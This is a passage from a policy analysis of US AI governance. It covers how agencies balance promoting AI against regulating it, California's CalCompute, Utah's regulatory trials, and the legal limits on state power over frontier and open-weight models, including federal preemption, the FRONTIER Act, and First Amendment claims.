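His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds more specifically that agencies struggled largely because their programs made staff support and restrain the same people or companies, which left the staff unsure what came first. Ranking the duties or separating the staff can reduce the conflict, but he warns that these remedies can cause neglect or poor coordination instead.

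Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show when duties are better combined in one agency. Combining them does harm by making priorities unclear, but this can be worth accepting if the tasks need close coordination. In the model, the need for coordination grows along with the damage from unclear priorities, so the agencies that legislators most want to split may be the ones where a split would do the most harm.

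For AI, the most useful test from this research is whether the state would help and restrain the same developers. Giving a university hospital free computing time conflicts little with safety rules for a frontier company, but a tax credit for publishing frontier weights would conflict with those rules a great deal.

### CalCompute

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, mostly passes that test because its purpose under SB 53 is to support research that benefits the public. The state would set it up within the University of California if possible, with its own staff to run it and help users.

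A 14-member consortium was supposed to design CalCompute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee three others, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The law reserves no seat for open-source developers, though some could qualify as experts. It also lets the university accept private donations for CalCompute, so the state would need a policy on gifts from the companies it regulates.

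In December 2026 CalCompute was still only a plan. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left it out of the budget during a review in May. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, had warned that the official consortium could not form without an appropriation. An independent group already working with the Government Operations Agency then organized its own consortium with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and organizations such as New York's Empire AI, a state-backed computing project.

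The group plans to report by January 1 on who has computing power in California, who needs it and how institutions could share it. The official report, due the same day, must also estimate the cost of CalCompute and recommend funding sources, a governance structure and rules for its use. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of required reports, lists no filing.

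In its November recommendations, the Government Operations Agency proposed that independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. The same machines could then support both open innovation and safety oversight. In Biber's theory, a combined agency works better when its duties overlap in this way. But the consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of what communities need. If computing time ran short, someone would have to choose between testing a new model and supporting a nonprofit's health project.

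Few users of a modest cluster would become frontier developers. With 500 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than six years. But fine-tuning an open model with 10^22 operations would take less than six hours. A student could use the cluster to remove a powerful model's safeguards, so the state would have the same problem as a private hosting company. The state could keep logs and review risky projects before they began.

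The proposal to fund CalCompute through a surcharge on auditors' fees creates a more direct conflict, because the state would also license the auditors and could remove them. If those fees came to $50 million a year and the surcharge was 10 percent, CalCompute would receive $5 million a year. Removing an auditor with a fifth of the market could cost it $1 million a year if no other auditor took over the work. The history of MMS suggests that the staff who collect the money should be separate from those who judge the auditors.

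### Utah's regulatory trials

Utah gives one small office both jobs. Its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. A company that thinks a state rule hinders a useful product can apply to the office for a trial. The office can offer temporary relief, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation before a penalty. It can also limit who uses the product and require safeguards. A trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once.

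The office made an early agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with another company, Doctronic, whose AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The office also advises legislators, and its research on mental health chatbots contributed to a 2025 law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

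The office's promotion work helps with safety, because the office learns about new risks from the companies it assists. But it may judge its own trials too generously, since a failed trial would reflect badly on the officials who approved it. Another part of the Department of Commerce, the Division of Consumer Protection, enforces the Act's disclosure rules, which provides some separation between promotion and enforcement.

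Utah's approach works because a trial can end. If the prescription system makes mistakes, Doctronic can switch it off. If a state allowed a 12-month trial of open weights, people would still have their copies after the trial ended. A state could use the approach to test a hosted model before its developer publishes the weights, but not to test open release itself.

### The European and federal AI offices

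The European Commission set up the European AI Office in 2024 to support AI development and enforce many of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office has separate units for safety, compliance, and research and innovation. It organized the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models and supports programs that give start-ups time on public supercomputers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

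The units have different jobs but the same leaders, who also want Europe to compete with the United States and China. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly to reduce the burden on companies. The Act provides some outside pressure for safety through a panel of independent scientists, which can formally alert the Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. Companies and civil society groups advise through a separate forum.

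The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power of its own to approve or forbid a release, so its two duties conflict less directly. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. He also told it to assess risks from American and foreign AI and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

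CAISI depends on companies' cooperation, which may make it reluctant to offend them. Its duty to help American companies could also affect what it publishes about their rivals. In September 2025 it reported that models from China's DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Skeptics could repeat the tests because DeepSeek had published the models' weights. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had another check, because Britain's AI Security Institute shared responsibility for the result.

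### Four arrangements and one disputed release

Suppose a company plans to publish the best open-weight model in the United States. Testers find that, with its safeguards removed, the model breaks into poorly maintained hospital networks somewhat more often than the open models already online. Universities want the weights for research, and hospitals want three months to fix their software. Suppose also that the state can delay a release for up to 90 days. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not include this power.

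| Arrangement | Closest example | Who decides on the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office with both duties | Utah's AI office | The office's director | Outsiders may never see the disagreement |
| Separate offices under one agency | The European AI Office's units | The head of the agency | Both sides have the same boss |
| A safety office with an advisory seat for open developers | The committee planned in SB 1047 | The safety office | Open developers can only persuade |
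| Full separation | US nuclear regulation since 1974 | The safety agency | The agency gets little credit for useful releases |

A single office could move fastest. Its director might know both the testers and the universities well enough to arrange a compromise, such as 30 days in which hospitals use the model on the company's servers to find their own weaknesses. But the public might see only the final decision. If the director had spent two years persuading the company to open a laboratory in the state, outsiders could not tell how much that had influenced the decision.

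If the agency had separate offices, one could recommend a delay and the other an immediate release, and the head of the agency would choose. Publishing both recommendations afterwards would let legislators see which office's advice the head usually followed. Publication would not protect either office from a governor who had already told the head what to decide.

An advisory seat would let open developers explain what researchers would lose during a delay. Biber describes a similar arrangement between agencies, in which one comments on another's decisions but cannot change them. This takes few resources and can bring out facts that the deciding office missed. Its value depends on whether that office is willing to listen, so a safety adviser inside an office devoted to promotion might have even less influence.

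Fully separate agencies make it clear who is responsible for safety. The safety agency would decide on the delay, and an agency that supports open AI could object in public. New York is close to this arrangement, because its AI safety office is in a financial regulator and Empire AI is a separate project. But the safety agency would be blamed if a hospital were hacked and get little credit for new research, so it might impose the full 90-day delay when 30 days would be enough.

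Biber thinks splitting agencies has limited use because many goals are too closely connected to separate. He calls it "just plain silly" to put different agencies in charge of logging, mining and grazing on the same land. Releasing a model is also a single decision, but most promotion of AI doesn't involve that decision. A university can run a computing cluster and an economic development office can award grants without deciding which frontier models are safe to publish.

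If a decision can't be reversed, there is a case for giving the power to delay it to an office that has no duty to promote open innovation. That office should still have to consider the benefits of openness. Before ordering a delay, it could publish a short statement of who would lose access and for how long, and answer objections from the agency that supports open AI.

Federal environmental law offers a precedent. Since 1970, it has required agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Biber notes that this led some agencies to hire biologists and other specialists, who gradually changed how the agencies worked. The requirement also created a lot of paperwork, with about 500 full studies and 50,000 shorter ones a year by 2002. An AI office's studies would need strict limits on length and time, since an open model can fall behind its rivals within months.

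### Conflicts that remain

Somebody still has to decide between an earlier release and a safer one. If two agencies disagree and a third settles the dispute, the third has to weigh both goals. The legislature could make the decision itself, as Congress did in 1964 when it took the power to designate wilderness areas from agencies that some people thought too favorable to logging. Legislators could not vote on each new model, so a more realistic option is for them to set in advance how much marginal risk a release may add.

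Political pressure would also remain after any reorganization. Governor Newsom's September order says California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies and calls innovation "fully compatible" with appropriate guardrails. They often are compatible, but a rule against dangerous releases would sometimes block a profitable one. The state is also a customer. In June, Newsom announced that state agencies could buy Anthropic's AI assistant at half price. Even a fully independent safety agency would depend on elected officials for its budget, and those officials would still want the companies to stay in California.

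An agency's need for expertise also ties it to the industry. Cuéllar and Dean Ball both contributed to the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, and both have joined AI companies. Ball, an adviser to the study, is now at OpenAI. A state could require its officials to wait before joining a company they had regulated, but if the wait were too long, the state might be unable to hire people who understood the models.

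Separate agencies with the same test results could also disagree about whether a needless delay or an irreversible release is the worse mistake. A state that kept renewing a short delay would in effect ban the model. As with emergency shutdown orders, the law could require stronger evidence for each renewal. It could also let the company publish after a set date unless a court extends the delay.

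## How far can a US state's authority over frontier models reach?

A US state can regulate frontier developers that do business there until a federal law displaces its own, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no such law. The Constitution also stops states from burdening interstate trade excessively or restricting speech without good reason. Both limits matter more for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer cannot publish weights in only one state and can argue that publishing them is speech. A state can also do little in practice to enforce its law against a Chinese laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download.

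### Federal preemption and the December 2025 order

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. It can happen in three ways. Congress may state outright that it is displacing state law. A state law may conflict with a federal one, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Or Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left states no room. In each case, a court normally needs a federal statute, or a regulation authorized by one, to find a state law preempted.

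The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without a new statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, but the task force can still ask a court to strike a law down on constitutional grounds. The funding condition is valid only if Congress authorized it and it is clear and related to the purpose of the grant.

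In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as "impliedly preempted" by federal rules against deceiving consumers. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. The theory, as framed in the December order, is that a state cannot make a company alter a model's truthful output. This theory fits SB 53 badly, because publishing a safety framework does not change a model's output.

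No court has tested these arguments, but federal pressure can evidently influence a state legislature without a court judgment. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any ruling. Colorado's legislators had already been debating changes, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason. In Utah, a frontier AI bill failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

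### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) reads the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium but sees lasting pressure to centralize authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not override them.

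Their next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It would require frameworks, audits and incident reports much like those in the state laws, and put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of them. In return, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Because of the word "new", it could be disputed whether this covers existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

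The table applies the July text to California's existing law and its November proposals.

| State measure | Likely result under the July text |
|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports | Displaced |
| Incident reports | Displaced |
| Mandatory outside testing | Displaced |
| Baseline safety standards | Not listed, but the state could not require outside checks on them |
| Cap on automated AI research | Not listed, but the state could not require the disclosures needed to enforce it |
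| Emergency shutdown orders | Not listed, though a court could find a conflict with the federal emergency power |
| Whistleblower protection | Not listed |
| Lawsuits under general business or nuisance law | Expressly preserved |

The bill would leave two gaps that matter for open models. Its federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower, while its ban on state rules covers AI models of any size. If a company published an efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, neither level of government could make it disclose catastrophic risks under a frontier law. The ban also protects anyone who "trains" a model, which could include a 12-person firm that fine-tunes downloaded weights. A state could still regulate how the firm uses its model, but the firm might argue that it is a developer and therefore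 exempt from state incident reporting.

The timing could also have left a gap of up to a year between the end of state framework duties and the start of federal ones. Large developers would have had a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the clause displacing state law had no delay.

The bill goes further on shutdown than any current state law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. The developer could get a hearing within the department, but courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

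An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not bind a university running its own downloaded copy. The federal government would therefore have no more power than California to recall published weights. The bill treats releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a company that hosted a model first and published it later might have to assess and report the model's risks again.

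On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text is not yet public, and the effect would depend largely on how a court compared the state and federal laws. The July bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California decided SB 53 did not cover. California's law is less protective on that point. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A court that compared the laws clause by clause would keep California's stronger parts, while one that compared them as a whole might have to choose one law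 over the other.

The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). If every member voted, they would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate to reach the two-thirds required to override a veto. A federal law therefore needs either President Trump's agreement or substantial Republican support. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

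### Voluntary testing and the June export controls

The federal government has influenced releases by other means. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment. CSIS notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also have testing agreements with CAISI.

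Ten days after the order, the government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the Commerce Department required export licenses for the models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. An online service cannot easily check every customer's citizenship, and Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

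The description is fair about the effect. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to ask officials before it releases anything. But the voluntary framework is not an ordinary licensing system, which would have published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

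The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encourages developers to publish open-source and open-weight models, partly so that people around the world build on American models. It leaves release decisions to developers and promises to support open models, including by improving access to computing power for start-ups and universities. The plan is not a statute, so a state rule that discouraged open release would not be preempted merely for contradicting it.

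The two policies conflict when a developer is about to publish a capable model. The June restriction worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. Export rules generally do not cover software that is already freely available, so officials with similar doubts about an open model would have to act before its release, even though the government has said it prefers to leave that decision to the developer.

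### When a federal rule can replace California's

In SB 53, California planned for federal rules by letting its Office of Emergency Services (OES) designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's. The federal standard can be only a guidance document. Once a developer tells OES it will follow that standard, meeting it satisfies California's reporting rule, and falling short violates state law. California could therefore penalize a company for ignoring federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary.

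If California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) designated a federal standard for incident reporting, companies would not have to file two reports on one incident. But California might lose information, because the federal standard does not have to require a report to the state. OES could ask its federal counterpart for copies but might not get them. The voluntary framework for early access is a poor candidate for designation because it covers testing models before release rather than reporting incidents afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would be a better candidate if Congress passed them as minimum standards that states could exceed. OES could then accept federal reports without the state giving up its other powers.

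### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with it too much. A state law that discriminates against businesses from other states is nearly always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

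The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, even on farms in other states. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers elsewhere had to pay for most of the changes. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct beyond its borders. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have this effect, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case by five votes to four. The justices disagreed about whether judges can weigh a financial cost against a moral benefit. Challengers can still argue that a state law's burden on interstate commerce outweighs its benefits, but it is difficult to win on that argument.

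SB 53 looks safe under this decision because it treats Texan and Californian companies alike, and publishing a framework costs a large developer little. A shutdown order would be easier to challenge. A pork producer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a company that switches off a model loses its customers in all 50 states. The Court also left open a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California used a similar principle to strike down a rule requiring California residents to pay artists royalties on art they sold in other states.

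Suppose California ordered a Seattle company not to publish a model's weights. An order limited to California would achieve little, because even if the company blocked downloads from Californian internet addresses, anyone in Nevada could repost the files. An order covering all publication would protect Californians better, but it would also restrict what people in every other state could download. California would have to show a substantial danger to its own residents, and its case would be stronger against a company that trained the model in California.

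### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment argument comes from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a government license to publish an encryption program online because officials treated publication as an export. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code can be expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

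Weights are a weaker candidate for protection than source code, because nobody can learn a method by reading a trillion numbers as a programmer can by reading code. Defenders of open release can reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that information keeps its protection even when people need a computer to interpret it. That reply is stronger for a university publishing a model for research than for a company distributing a commercial product.

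A state might still be able to regulate model weights even if courts treated them as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Under that approach, a rule must serve a substantial public interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass casualties would qualify, but the state would still need evidence that the particular model was dangerous. A developer could argue that delaying a model no stronger than those already online restricted speech without any public benefit.

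In 2025, a federal appeals court further helped the states by rejecting a challenge to New Jersey's ban on sharing files for 3D-printed guns. It held that computer code is not automatically protected as speech and that the company behind the files had not shown what the files expressed. No appeals court has decided how this reasoning applies to a large model's weights.

The form of a rule may matter as much as its subject. Courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to meet short deadlines, get a prompt decision from a judge, and carry the burden of proof. If a court treated model weights as speech, a 90-day hold with no judge involved would be vulnerable. A duty to test a model and report the results before publishing it would be easier to defend, although developers could object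 to being forced to speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other disputed content. SB 53's reports mostly cover technical risks, so they are closer to the factual product disclosures that courts usually allow.

### Weights posted from abroad

A state can sue a foreign company if the company deliberately sought business there and the claim relates to that business. California has a reasonable argument that it can sue Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, over a hosted model that Moonshot sells to Californians. Posting weights for the whole world is harder to describe as seeking business in California. In 2011 the Supreme Court barred New Jersey courts from hearing a case against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had aimed at the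 American market in general rather than at New Jersey specifically.

A state might win in court and still achieve little, because a Chinese laboratory with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a fine, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to collect it. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "foreign commerce", but federal officials would have the same trouble collecting fines. A state would also struggle to find out how much computing power the laboratory had used, so it might be unable to show that a frontier law applied.

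The state has more influence over American companies that distribute foreign models. It could bar cloud companies with Californian customers from running a particular model. It might order a site such as Hugging Face to remove the model's files, though the site could invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from state claims over material other people post. The state can also decline to use a model in its own offices. A measure aimed at China as a country would be riskier, because in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, holding that it interfered with federal sanctions. Hosting companies may face federal pressure anyway, since WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at those that offer Chinese open-weight models.

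The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a state cannot withdraw them. Delaying a weaker American model would therefore prevent little harm, because residents could still use a stronger Chinese one. A state could prevent much more harm if an American laboratory planned to publish weights as capable as the best closed models, since that release would be months ahead of anything a Chinese laboratory had published. The state would also have jurisdiction over the company.

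### One national rule or several state ones

Industry groups argue that separate state laws are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting them would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but those totals cover every kind of AI law. Only three states have frontier laws, and their requirements are very similar, so cost is a weak argument for preempting the frontier laws in particular.

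A better argument is that some decisions affect the whole country. If California shut down a widely used model, hospitals in Ohio would lose it because of an official Ohioans didn't elect. Two states could also issue contradictory orders during the same emergency. The federal government has intelligence that states lack, and it can negotiate with China. California accepts some of this logic within its own borders, since SB 53 prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

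Supporters of state laws argue that there is no national rule yet, and that Congress can learn from what states try. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones became law, which gives Congress a tested starting point. States can also act if a federal office loses its staff or its willingness to do so. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

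Federal and state governments can share some of the enforcement. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules. A state's lawsuit would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on them. Companies would have one set of duties and more than one enforcer, but a state that thought the federal duties too weak could not add its own in the three displaced areas. Floor preemption would let the state add duties, but companies would again have to follow different rules in different states.
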